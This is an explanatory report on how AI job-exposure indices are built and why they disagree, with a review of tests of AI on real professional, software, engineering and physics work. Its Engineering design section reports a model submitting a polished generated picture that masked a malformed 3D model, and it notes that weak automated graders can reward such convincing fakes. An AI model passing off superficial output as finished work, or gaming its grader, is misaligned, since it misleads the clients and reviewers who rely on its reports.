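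Some tasks are too rare to reach the minimum of 100 uses, which is the same for every task however many people do it. A task specific to mining engineers needs as many recorded uses as one that over a million software developers do every day, so small specialties will tend to score lower even if their members use AI just as much. The samples also covered only about a week each, and demand for some work is seasonal. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that tax-related requests on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A sample from August or November would largely miss that work.

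For these reasons, when Mouchel and colleagues calibrate their index to usage, they give less weight to zero usage if their raters think AI could do the task. Students can apply the same caution. Zero usage for a lifeguard is good evidence of low exposure because the capability ratings are also low, but it is much weaker evidence for a desk task in a small engineering field.

A score above zero means that people find Claude useful for a task, but not necessarily that it halves the time the task takes. Mouchel and colleagues built one version of their index without Claude data, and its raters judged 12 percent of the tasks with recorded Claude use to be unexposed under the half-time test. Most of these tasks involved some drafting or documentation, but other work took up most of the time. An engineer, for example, may well use Claude to write up a site inspection without finishing the inspection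 any sooner.

### Whose work the records describe

Early users of Claude were highly technical. In the June report, Anthropic attributes roughly 30 percent of Claude usage to computing and mathematical occupations, which make up 4 percent of US employment. Programming tasks therefore pass the minimum easily. Programmers do use Claude heavily, so their high score isn't wrong, but the skew toward technical users exaggerates the gap between their work and work in fields that adopted AI later.

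The records also describe tasks without identifying the occupations of the people who do them. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users in 2026 and linked their answers to their usage. Managers made up 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4 percent of sessions. Anthropic attributes the gap to managers using Claude for things other than management. Similarly, when a civil engineer asks Claude for a short program to process survey data, the request probably counts toward a programming task and not toward civil engineering.

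Survey respondents said AI could do more of their work than the observed exposure of their occupations suggests. They all use one AI product frequently, so they are a poor sample of workers in general, and few people do every task listed for their occupation. Still, their answers fall between observed exposure and the higher scores based on what AI could do in theory. We would expect the true figure to be roughly there if people don't yet use AI for everything it can do.

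As adoption spreads, scores may rise even if AI doesn't improve. Anthropic finds that its newest users bring tasks from lower-paid work, so more tasks should pass the minimum as more kinds of people start using Claude. The automated share can also rise if users move the same task from Claude's chat service or Cowork, its tool for longer office tasks, to Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Writing a blog post typically takes 13 rounds of discussion in chat or Cowork, while the typical Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human request.

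Anthropic's fifth report in the series covers use in February 2026, according to its *Economic Research* page, and the June report replaced the weekly samples with continuous sampling. But the observed exposure scores published in March 2026 are still based on use in August and November 2025.

### The dependence on the 2023 ratings

Observed exposure is partly a capability-based measure because it requires a task to have a beta of at least 0.5. Steele and Cruz report that about 44 percent of tasks fail this requirement. Those tasks score zero however often people use Claude for them.

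So far, this requirement excludes little activity. Massenkoff and McCrory find that 68 percent of Claude usage goes to tasks the 2023 raters thought a chat window could speed up, and only 3 percent to tasks they considered unexposed. The requirement will matter more as AI improves, because if a model learns to do something the raters ruled out, observed exposure can't reflect the change until someone updates the ratings. Massenkoff and McCrory accept that the ratings could be updated.

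The requirement also makes agreement between beta and observed exposure weak evidence for either measure. A task with a beta of zero must have an observed exposure of zero, so the two measures agree on it by construction. Mouchel and colleagues removed this effect by looking only at tasks that meet the requirement. Among pairs of these tasks where only one had recorded use, that one had the higher beta about 54 percent of the time, counting ties as half, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance.

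## Why exposure indices disagree

Steele and Cruz list the most exposed occupation in each of six indices, and no two match: data warehousing specialists, telephone operators, genetic counsellors, wastewater treatment operators, mechanical drafters and telemarketers. The indices disagree partly because they use different evidence of AI. But researchers who use the same questions and task list can also get very different scores, depending on which model does the rating, how much weight is given to software that nobody has built yet, what the raters have read, and how old the ratings are.

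### Abilities, patents and machine learning

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, scored abilities instead of tasks. O*NET rates how much each occupation needs 52 abilities, such as deductive reasoning and manual dexterity. The researchers picked ten applications in which AI was advancing quickly, including reading comprehension, translation, image recognition and abstract strategy games. For each application, 200 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, judged whether it was relevant to each ability. A job's score is a weighted average:

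A = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅₂a₅₂) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₅₂)

where aⱼ is the exposure of ability j, and wⱼ reflects how important and how prevalent that ability is in the job.

Under this method, a job can score high because it draws on abilities related to AI, even if AI can't do any of its tasks. Verbal and explanatory abilities get high exposure scores, so genetic counsellors rank first, and lawyers and teachers rank near the top.

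*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (Webb, 2020) uses patents as a record of what inventors were trying to get AI to do. Webb extracted pairs of a verb and its object from the titles of AI patents. A hypothetical title such as "Method for predicting water quality" would give "predict, quality". Webb did the same for about 18,000 O*NET task descriptions, using a hierarchy of meanings to match similar nouns, and scored each job by how common its pairs were among the patents.

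This method favours inventions that companies can patent, which are more often machines and industrial processes than programs built on top of a chatbot. Wastewater treatment operators and civil engineering technicians rank as the two most exposed occupations. Physical and scientific jobs generally rank high, whereas most indices designed to measure exposure to language models rank physical jobs low.

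Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations and the Economy?*, asked online workers to rate 2,069 of O*NET's detailed work activities on 23 criteria. These included whether a machine can read the inputs and outputs, whether the work follows rules, whether training data exists, and how much is at stake. High stakes lowered the score, so a safety-critical calculation would lose points even if a machine could do it perfectly. The half-time test of Eloundou and colleagues has no separate penalty for stakes.

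The resulting scores hardly vary: on a scale from 1 to 5, every occupation falls between 2.83 and 3.91, with a standard deviation of 0.11. When researchers rescale the index to compare it with others, a difference of a tenth of a point becomes almost a full standard deviation. A slightly different group of respondents could plausibly have produced a difference that small, so the exact ranking isn't very reliable.

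### How far the rankings differ

The table sets these three indices beside two newer ones.

| Index | What it compares with jobs | Two most exposed occupations | Exposure as pay rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | Criteria for machine learning | Mechanical drafters, morticians | No clear change |
| Webb | Titles of AI patents | Wastewater treatment operators, civil engineering technicians | Rises |
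| Felten, Raj and Seamans | AI applications, by way of abilities | Genetic counsellors, financial examiners | Rises most clearly |
| Eloundou and colleagues | What a language model could do | Telephone operators, telemarketers | Rises |
| Steele and Cruz | Use of Claude and ChatGPT | Data warehousing specialists, business intelligence analysts | Rises |

Steele and Cruz put all the indices on a common scale and plotted them against each other in pairs. For Eloundou and colleagues, they used GPT-4's rating of how much of each task a language model could do by itself. This rating correlates at about 0.94 with beta across tasks. Agreement was weak overall. The patent index, the machine-learning index and Frey and Osborne's probabilities correspond very little with each other or with later measures.

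Two pairs of indices agree better. Steele and Cruz's own index and Anthropic's observed exposure have a correlation of 0.89, but both rely heavily on records of Claude use from 2025. The other pair, the ability scores of Felten and colleagues and the task ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, used different raters, questions and units of work, so their agreement is some evidence that both capture something real. But they would also agree if both mainly measured how much of a job consists of reading, writing and reasoning. In that case, they would distinguish a physicist from a plumber well but would be much less useful for distinguishing a physicist from an electrical engineer, which is the kind of comparison that students choosing between technical degrees need.

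To depend less on any single method, Steele and Cruz average the five indices in the table. They leave out observed exposure because it overlaps so much with their own index, and Frey and Osborne's index because it is the oldest and least like the rest. Their own index relies heavily on judgement. For the part that uses Claude data, they assume that AI could do 80 percent of the tasks people use Claude for most, 50 to 70 percent of those they use it for less, and 5 percent of those they don't use it for. They lower the figure to 40 percent for some popular tasks that people mostly do together with Claude, such as teaching and counselling.

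Averaging indices works best when they are noisy measures of the same thing. These indices partly measure different things, and an extreme score on one can outweigh the others. Suppose an occupation is two standard deviations above the mean on the patent index and half a standard deviation below it on the other four. Its average is (2 − 4 × 0.5)/5 = 0, so it looks typical even though it scores below average on four of the five indices.

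Steele and Cruz then compared the average with median salaries from 2022. Healthcare practice has more occupations with above-median pay and below-median exposure than any other field. Occupations in computing, engineering, management, finance, law and education mostly have above-median pay and above-median exposure. The newer indices agree about computing. Engineering is less certain, because the patent index rates it as especially exposed for reasons that have little to do with language models. Steele and Cruz tested how the average for broad types of work changed without the oldest indices, but they kept the patent index in throughout, so the test doesn't show where engineering would fall without it.

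### One rubric and three models

Exposure scores can differ even when the study design is the same. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, apply the half-time test to identical O*NET tasks under the 2023 instructions. The models agreed on between 57 and 73 percent of the labels, close to the 65.6 percent agreement between people and GPT-4 in the original study. But mean exposure ranged from 0.14 with Gemini to 0.51 with Claude.

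Popular accounts describe these two figures differently. Yin's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026) calls them the share of occupations with high direct exposure. In the research paper they are average scores, so Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* describes them as the share of an average job's tasks that AI could affect. Northwestern gives a separate range for highly exposed occupations, from 3 percent under one model to 51 percent under another.

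Exposure scores for a single occupation can vary even more. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that GPT-4 originally scored economists at 10 percent, while GPT-5 scored them at just over 50 percent and Claude at 80 percent. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, but Gemini rated them as much less exposed.

Some of the rise in exposure scores since GPT-4 probably reflects progress in AI. Newer models were trained on text about AI abilities that did not exist in early 2023, and GPT-5's scores are on average about twice GPT-4's. This progress can't explain the gap between Gemini and Claude, which are much closer in age. That gap seems to come from different interpretations of the question. Claude tends to rate managing and supervising people as work AI can do, so it scores chief executives and factory supervisors as highly exposed, while Gemini rates the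 same jobs very low.

The Financial Times reports that the scores from GPT-4, the oldest model, come closest to actual use of AI, but this may not make it the best rater. If the comparison used Anthropic's observed exposure, it favored GPT-4, because that measure gives a zero to every task that the 2023 ratings exclude. The newer models' scores may also reflect uses that haven't spread yet.

In *AI Exposure Scores*, a review from the research arm of the AI company Cohere, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) report that the three models' scores differ most for supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental with physical work. The scores are similar for purely physical and purely linguistic work. Many engineering jobs combine calculation, site or laboratory work, and responsibility for other people, so their scores are likely to be among the less stable.

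Yin and colleagues also tested whether the choice of rater affects conclusions about employment. They used a difference-in-differences method, which compares changes in employment between more and less exposed groups. For individual workers, the size of the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold between raters. For counties, one rater's scores gave a statistically significant negative effect, while another's gave a positive effect that was not significant. The positive result is compatible with no effect, so Yin's later summary that one model "predicted employment gains" is rather strong. The disagreement is still a serious problem for the research, because a reader who saw only one version could conclude either that AI had reduced employment or that it had done nothing.

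### The same ranking at a different level

Two raters can rank jobs identically and still disagree about how exposed the jobs are. Suppose one scores five jobs at 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, and the other scores each job 0.15 higher. The correlation between their scores is 1, because adding a constant to all of one rater's scores, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the correlation. But the first rater's mean score is 0.40 and the second's is 0.55, and the first rates one job above 0.5 while the second rates three.

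*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) presents an index that comes close to this situation. The index aims to identify which tasks AI could learn in the future through reinforcement learning, rather than which it can do today. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results.

Raters first decide whether a task requires a physical body. If it does, it scores zero, as 43.9 percent of tasks did. Otherwise they give it from 1 to 10 points on each of eight qualities: how reliably someone can check the result, how cheaply software can simulate the setting, how much of the relevant information is available, how little the task varies, how short the chain of decisions is, how quickly and precisely feedback arrives, how easily programs can reach the tools, and whether the work leaves a product to inspect. If S is the average of the eight,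 the task's score is

RL = 100 × (S − 1)/9

so an average of 5.5 gives a score of 50. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by importance.

Computing and mathematical occupations have the highest average score, 56.1, and construction has the lowest, 7.6. The ranking is broadly similar to the one in Eloundou and colleagues, with some large exceptions. Power plant operators score much higher here, because their work involves little text but has clear outcomes that software can simulate. Microbiologists and chief executives score much lower.

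Three models rated the tasks, and the correlations between their scores ranged from 0.868 to 0.898. For occupations, the main rater's correlations with the other two were 0.971 and 0.965. These are higher partly because errors on single tasks tend to cancel out when task scores are averaged. Even so, one model gave the average occupation 33.1 points, while the other two gave it 29.0 and 29.3.

Much of this consistency may come from the question about physical work, on which the models agreed for 93.6 to 95.3 percent of tasks. Suppose two raters agreed perfectly about which 56 percent of tasks need no physical work and gave all the others zero. Even if their scores for that 56 percent were unrelated, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, the correlation over all tasks would be about 0.83. A correlation between 0.87 and 0.90 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the models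 agree about desk jobs. An average of eight ratings also changes gradually, unlike the half-time test, in which a small change in the estimated time saving can move a task from no exposure to full exposure.

The models in Yin and colleagues' study rank jobs differently, as well as scoring them at different levels. An employment estimate that uses the scores directly changes sign depending on the model, which could not happen if one model's scores were simply higher by a constant or twice as large. Northwestern University quotes Yin as saying that the models' rankings "barely correlate". The two studies therefore conflict to some extent, probably because one asks raters about fixed features of a task and the other asks them to judge what AI can do.

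### The credit for software nobody has built

AI could speed up some tasks only with additional software. An index's integration weight is the credit, from 0 to 1, that these tasks receive. Beta uses a weight of one half. Mouchel and colleagues recalculated their 2026 index and GPT-4's 2023 ratings with other weights. The table shows how many US workers, in millions, are in occupations that score above 0.5.

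| Integration weight | 2023 ratings | 2026 ratings, all raters equal | 2026 ratings, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With the 2023 ratings, the share of workers counted as exposed rises from about 4 percent to about 57 percent as tasks that need extra software are given more weight, even though the task labels stay the same. The newer ratings are less sensitive to this weight because they put fewer tasks in the classes it affects. The newer index finds more exposed workers than the old one when extra software gets no credit, but fewer when it gets full credit.

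The 0.5 threshold makes the swings larger. The civil engineer in the earlier example had one directly exposed task out of six and three that needed software or image reading. With equal time on each task, the engineer's score is 1/6 + 3/6 × the weight, which passes 0.5 once the weight is more than two thirds. The software developer, with three directly exposed tasks and two that need software, passes 0.5 at any weight above zero. So only the developer counts as highly exposed at a moderate weight, but both do at a weight of 0.75.

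Occupations' rankings change less than the counts do. The rank correlation between the 2023 ratings and the fitted 2026 index is 0.92 at a weight of one half or more, but only 0.54 at a weight of zero.

Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the right weight, because it depends on how much unrealised potential one wants to count. The index's purpose can still narrow the choice. A low weight suits a study of this year's layoffs, since software that doesn't exist yet can't have caused them. A higher weight makes more sense for someone starting a four-year degree, because companies may well have built that software by graduation.

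### What the raters have read

The 2023 raters had only the instructions and a description of the work. Mouchel and colleagues had their seven models rate every task twice, once with roughly the same information and once with background material added. This included up to five passages from recent news and research, six facts about the occupation's working conditions (such as how often people talk face to face), and a rule to label each task by its most time-consuming part.

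With the background material, the mean task score fell from 0.465 to 0.311, and the number of workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 fell from 69.0 million to 39.0 million. The material did not make the models better at ranking tasks. They scored a task with recorded Claude use above one with no recorded use about 81 percent of the time without the material and 80 percent with it. They also became slightly worse at separating physical from non-physical work. The study can't show whether the passages, the working conditions or the rule lowered the scores, because it always used all three together.

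In an earlier paper from May, Mouchel and colleagues showed that evidence makes ratings more repeatable. They varied temperature, the setting that controls how random a language model's answers are. Raising it from 0 to 1 changed more than 20 percent of the labels when models had no evidence, and fewer than 1.6 percent when they did. But a model can repeat a mistake, especially if it reads the same misleading article every time. When labels made with and without evidence differed, both human and AI judges preferred the ones made with evidence in over 72 percent of cases. In their later paper, Mouchel and colleagues don't treat comparisons of this kind as evidence, because they had curated the sets of items.

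The passages come from English-language sources, and the news comes mostly from business and technology outlets, which report far more on AI in offices than on AI in physical work. A low score for a trade may therefore partly reflect a lack of coverage.

The last column of the table above combines scores from seven models, weighted to fit Claude use as closely as possible. Since about 92 percent of tasks have no recorded use, the best fit gave about half the weight to the model with the lowest scores. This fitting lowered the number of workers with scores above 0.5 from 39.0 million to 30.1 million and made exposure look more concentrated in well-paid work, where most Claude users are. The paper recommends the unfitted scores for anyone who wants to know what AI can do.

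Together, these changes move some occupations far from their 2023 scores. Court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while market research analysts rise from 0.50 to 0.89 and paralegals from 0.53 to 0.86. Nearly two thirds of occupations fall by at least 0.05, and 7 percent rise by at least that much.

### Ratings from 2023 in studies from 2026

A score can also be wrong because AI has changed since the score was produced. Lund and colleagues trace how new work keeps using the 2023 ratings, often without repeating the limitations that Eloundou and colleagues attached to them. By June 2026, the best models scored about 26 percent higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI. That figure can't be converted into a share of tasks, so it doesn't show how outdated any particular occupation's score is.

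The list of tasks has also aged. Since 2023, twelve quarterly updates to O*NET have added and dropped tasks and changed the ratings of others. The list describes American jobs, so a Danish study had to limit itself to occupations that cleanly match an American category, and a British one had to assume that jobs with corresponding codes involve the same work. Rankings that use these scores are therefore likely to be less accurate for students outside the United States, particularly for jobs that their country organises differently.

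If a new model rates the old list again, a higher score could come from progress in AI or from the new model's tendency to give higher ratings. Researchers could separate these effects by having the new model rate both the AI of 2023 and today's AI, or by having several models rate each.

Mouchel and colleagues designed their index for regular updating. Their software looks for new articles, rates a task again only if its five most relevant passages have changed, and keeps every dated version. This makes changes easier to trace if the seven models that rate the tasks stay the same. In principle they can, because anyone can download them and they are small enough to run on a single graphics processor. But if they were kept for years, they would be rating what newer, more capable models can do.

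### Combining indices

Because each index has different faults, several researchers have combined them. Frank and co-authors (2025), whose work Lund and colleagues review, found that exposure scores from the past decade are weakly and sometimes negatively correlated, and that none predicts unemployment risk well by itself. They combined five sets of scores, giving more weight to the more informative ones. The combination explained 29.8 percent of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations. Adding it to a model that already included education, skills and region raised the share of variation explained by 18 percentage points, to 75.5 percent.

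Education, skills and region already explain about 12 of the 29.8 points. The remaining 18 are substantial, but they don't show that AI caused the unemployment. Choosing weights to predict unemployment favours scores that correlate with it for any reason, including older kinds of automation and jobs that are always insecure. The combined index is better suited to identifying occupations where people often lose work than to measuring how much AI contributes to those losses.

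BLS used five sources for the exposure categories that accompany its employment projections for 2025 to 2035. It discarded the levels of their scores and did not fit anything to unemployment. The three theoretical sources are the ability scores of Felten and colleagues, the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, and the ratings of Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang, who applied the half-time test with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other two are the usage-based measures from Anthropic and Microsoft.

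For every source, BLS calculates each occupation's percentile rank, the share of occupations with a strictly lower score. Eloundou and colleagues published six versions, three from people and three from GPT-4, with integration weights of 0, one half and 1, so BLS takes the median of the six ranks. Some of the five sources don't cover all 831 occupations, so BLS estimated the 211 missing values, out of 4,155, from the other sources and the occupation's broad group. BLS then takes the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two usage ranks. An algorithm sorts occupations with similar pairs of medians into four groups: low, moderate, high and very high.

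Suppose an occupation has theoretical ranks of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.70, and usage ranks of 0.60 and 0.40. Its two medians are 0.75 and 0.50, and the algorithm groups it with occupations near that point. If the 0.95 were 0.80, nothing would change, because the median of three numbers is the middle one, however high the highest is. The median of two numbers is their average, so an odd result in either Anthropic's or Microsoft's data does affect the outcome.

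Ranks remove consistent differences in level between raters. If one rater scores every job 0.15 higher than another, both produce the same ranks. Ranks don't help when raters put jobs in a different order, as the three models of Yin and colleagues did. They can also exaggerate small differences near zero. If a quarter of occupations had an observed exposure of zero, they would all get a rank of 0, and an occupation with a single task just above the minimum would get a rank of at least 0.25.

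The five sources are also less independent than they look. Two of the three theoretical ones use the same half-time test, so when they agree, they determine the median whatever the ability scores are. Anthropic's measure also uses the 2023 ratings to decide which tasks count, so an error in that test could affect both medians. Combined indices generally have this weakness, because averaging reduces errors that differ between sources but not errors they share. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* goes further and calls exposure scores "conjecture" rather than measurement. That is fair for the theoretical scores but somewhat harsh on the usage-based ones, which start from records of what people did.

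BLS lists most of the method's limits. The theoretical sources assume AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023, the usage data may lean towards early adopters, and most sources leave out image and video generation. The categories don't distinguish automation from augmentation. They are also purely relative. A "very high" rating means that an occupation is more exposed than most others, and a "low" rating doesn't mean that it is safe from future technology. If AI could do twice as much of every job, the ranks and categories would stay the same.

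## Testing AI on complete technical work

Combining exposure indices can't correct a mistake that all the raters share. A more direct approach is to give an AI system the instructions and files for a real piece of work, then have people who know the field grade the result. In one such test in October 2025, the best AI did at least as well as professionals on nearly half of the assignments, but in another that month, it did so on only 2.5 percent of the projects.

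### Professional assignments graded blind

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI collected 1,320 assignments from 44 occupations for *GDPval* (2025). In each of the largest sectors of the US economy, they chose the occupations with the highest total earnings, provided that at least 60 percent of the occupation's tasks are digital. The list includes mechanical engineers, industrial engineers and software developers, but not civil engineers or physicists. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the assignments on their own work and supplied the files, which range from spreadsheets to computer-aided design (CAD) models. An assignment takes an expert about seven hours on average.

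For 220 of the assignments, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. The comparison wasn't perfectly blind, because some models have a recognisable style and one occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71 percent of the time. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 that December. Both models are now several generations old.

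The 220 assignments include only five per occupation. That is too few to tell whether AI is better at mechanical engineering than at software development, so GDPval is more useful for tracking AI's overall progress than for comparing degrees.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time AI saves if an expert has to check its work. Suppose the expert tries the model once and does the whole task again if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

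T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the time the model takes, R is the time the expert spends reviewing, w is the probability that the model's work is good enough, and H is the time the expert would need without AI. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and beat the human expert 39 percent of the time, so T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The model worked 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it made the expert only 1.12 times as fast.

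With these review times, AI saves time on an average assignment only if w is above about 28 percent. Halving the time, the test behind the 2023 exposure ratings, would require a w of about 78 percent. Even a model that always succeeded would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast, because reviewing still takes nearly two hours. The formula is probably too pessimistic about time, since an expert can often correct a flawed draft instead of starting again. But it leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that the expert misses. When other experts re-examined the assignments GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker. About 29 percent of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3 percent that were "catastrophic".

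### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents, systems that carry out a job over many steps using software tools. The researchers, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, assembled 240 projects, mostly bought from freelancers who had already completed them. The projects include architecture, product design, CAD, animation and data analysis. They had taken people a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9 hours.

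Three evaluators compared each piece of AI work with the freelancer's and voted on whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. They agreed 94.4 percent of the time, though high agreement is easier to reach when almost all the work fails. The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects, or about six. Evaluators judged nearly half of all the AI work to be of poor quality and more than a third to be incomplete. Failures included a video that lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

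The gap between this score and GDPval's has several likely causes. GDPval's instructions are unusually complete, and many of its assignments call for documents, spreadsheets or slides. The freelance projects are longer and rely more on images, sound and three-dimensional models, which AI handled badly in 2025. A client may also reject a whole project because of one bad file.

AI has since improved quickly at these projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8 percent. Some of the increase came from a better test setup, which gave agents up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs, and had a second agent criticise each draft. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 41.3 percent, or about 99 of the 240 projects, according to Hinchcliffe's *The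 Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent.

The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They met about two thirds of the grading criteria, which doesn't mean that two thirds of their work was usable. Epoch's later test of two newer models, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that no model met the standard the group expects of its employees. Eleven tasks from one organisation are a small sample, but they require a model to gather context for itself, as most office jobs do.

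### Software

Researchers often summarise AI's progress in software with a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. They measure length by how long a skilled person would take, however long the model takes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people on a set of mostly software tasks, ran models on the same tasks and fitted a curve, which one can write as

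P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the probability of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is eight hours and b is 1, the model completes 50 percent of eight-hour tasks, 80 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of 32-hour tasks. A long time horizon therefore doesn't imply reliability. In early 2025, the best model's horizon was about 50 minutes. Today's best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

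Some projects completed in 2026 were far larger. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes converting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the conversion took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026), one engineer did most of the work with support from a team, and the AI cost about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a team a year or two.

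The Bun conversion covered nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person could read carefully. At that speed, people have to supervise mostly by deciding what to test and relying on automated tests. Rewrites also suit AI particularly well because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do. A team starting a new product has no such reference and may not know what its customers want. These projects are strong evidence that AI can write and convert code on a large scale, but weaker evidence that it can decide what software a company should build.

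Time horizons also don't carry over well to other technical work. The Center for AI Safety found that AI's success on freelance projects did not fall as the time a person needed rose. The models couldn't do some work that a professional does quickly, such as playtesting a real-time game, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art projects that would take a person a long time. In GDPval, by contrast, AI did best on assignments of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. A student can't assume that an engineering task is safe from automation just because it takes a week.

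### Engineering design

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new AI model designed three working electronic devices from scratch during pre-release testing. A working device is better evidence of design ability than a plausible circuit diagram, because a single wrong connection can stop a device from working. But three successes don't show how often the model fails, or how well it would design a product that has to be cheap to manufacture and last for ten years.

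In one of the freelance CAD projects, the client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its stone changed from an emerald cut to a marquise cut. Fable 5's version was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded, and the Center for AI Safety judged the design unprofessional. Another project required realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom and a floor plan with dimensions, based on a scanned plan, photographs and measurements. Newer models drew more accurate plans, but even Fable 5's work would not have been accepted. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the bathroom was malformed.

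These examples are from July, and Fable 5.2 scores more than twice as high as Fable 5 on the freelance projects overall, so its CAD work is probably better too. But neither project required proof that a part would carry its load or survive vibration. A model's ability to draw a bracket is only weak evidence that it can show the bracket won't crack.

### Physics

AI has begun to produce new results in theoretical physics. Anthropic reports that its newest model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Credits Claude Fable 5.2 for Weak-Coupling Physics Result* (2026) describes a calculation about a theoretical phase transition associated with black holes. A preprint dated 7 November gives the resulting coefficient and credits an internal Claude research model. Other physicists can repeat such a calculation without a laboratory, which makes it a good fit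 for AI.

AI has advanced even further in the mathematics that physicists rely on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. At that level, the test can no longer distinguish between the best models. Someone still has to choose a problem worth solving and translate it into mathematics, but AI can increasingly do the calculation that follows.

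Much of physics is experimental, however. A physicist may spend weeks tracing noise in a detector to a loose cable, a faulty power supply or a lift in the next building. None of the results above involved that kind of work. AI's success in theoretical physics therefore applies to only part of what physics graduates do, and to even less of the work of those who build instruments.

### Why code and proofs have advanced fastest

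Code and mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check. A computer can run a program against a thousand tests in minutes, and a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a proof written in its language. According to Hinchcliffe, Anthropic's newest model took 30 hours, using about 1,000 agents, to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. People had already proved the theorem, but translating the proof by hand is extremely laborious.

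AI is easier to train on tasks whose results are easy to check. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so if a computer can recognise success, a company can run millions of attempts without paying anyone to grade them. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, whose index scores tasks by how well AI could learn them, note that a model trained this way could surpass the best human workers. If an expert needs an hour to grade each attempt, as in GDPval, grading millions of them would be far too expensive.

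Automatic tests also help when people use the finished model. Suppose an expert can keep asking GPT-5 for new attempts until one is good enough, and each has the same 39 percent chance of success. If each attempt takes 4.5 minutes to get and 109 minutes to review, the average time is (4.5 + 109)/0.39 = 291 minutes, which makes the expert about 1.4 times as fast as working without the model. If automatic tests cut the review to ten minutes, the average falls to (4.5 + 10)/0.39 = 37 minutes, and the expert is about 11 times as fast, even though the model is no better. The gain depends on tests that catch the errors that matter, which is one reason the ability to design good tests is valuable.

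Engineering design is harder to check automatically. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI agent to grade the freelance projects, the agent accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's products, while people accepted 6.3 percent. To catch GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture, a grader had to open the three-dimensional model and inspect its shape. Training a model against a grader that misses such fakes would reward convincing pictures over sound designs. Some properties of a design are much easier to test, such as whether two parts overlap or whether a circuit simulation gives the right voltage. AI will probably improve fastest in the parts of engineering that have reliable simulations, and more slowly where it takes years of use to show whether a design works.

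Checkability is only part of the explanation, because AI companies also have their own reasons to work on software first. They employ many programmers and can sell coding tools to many more. Progress may be slower on work that is hard to check, but it extends well beyond tasks with automatic checks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET. It found that AI was improving broadly and continuously, with little sign of sudden jumps confined to a few kinds of task.

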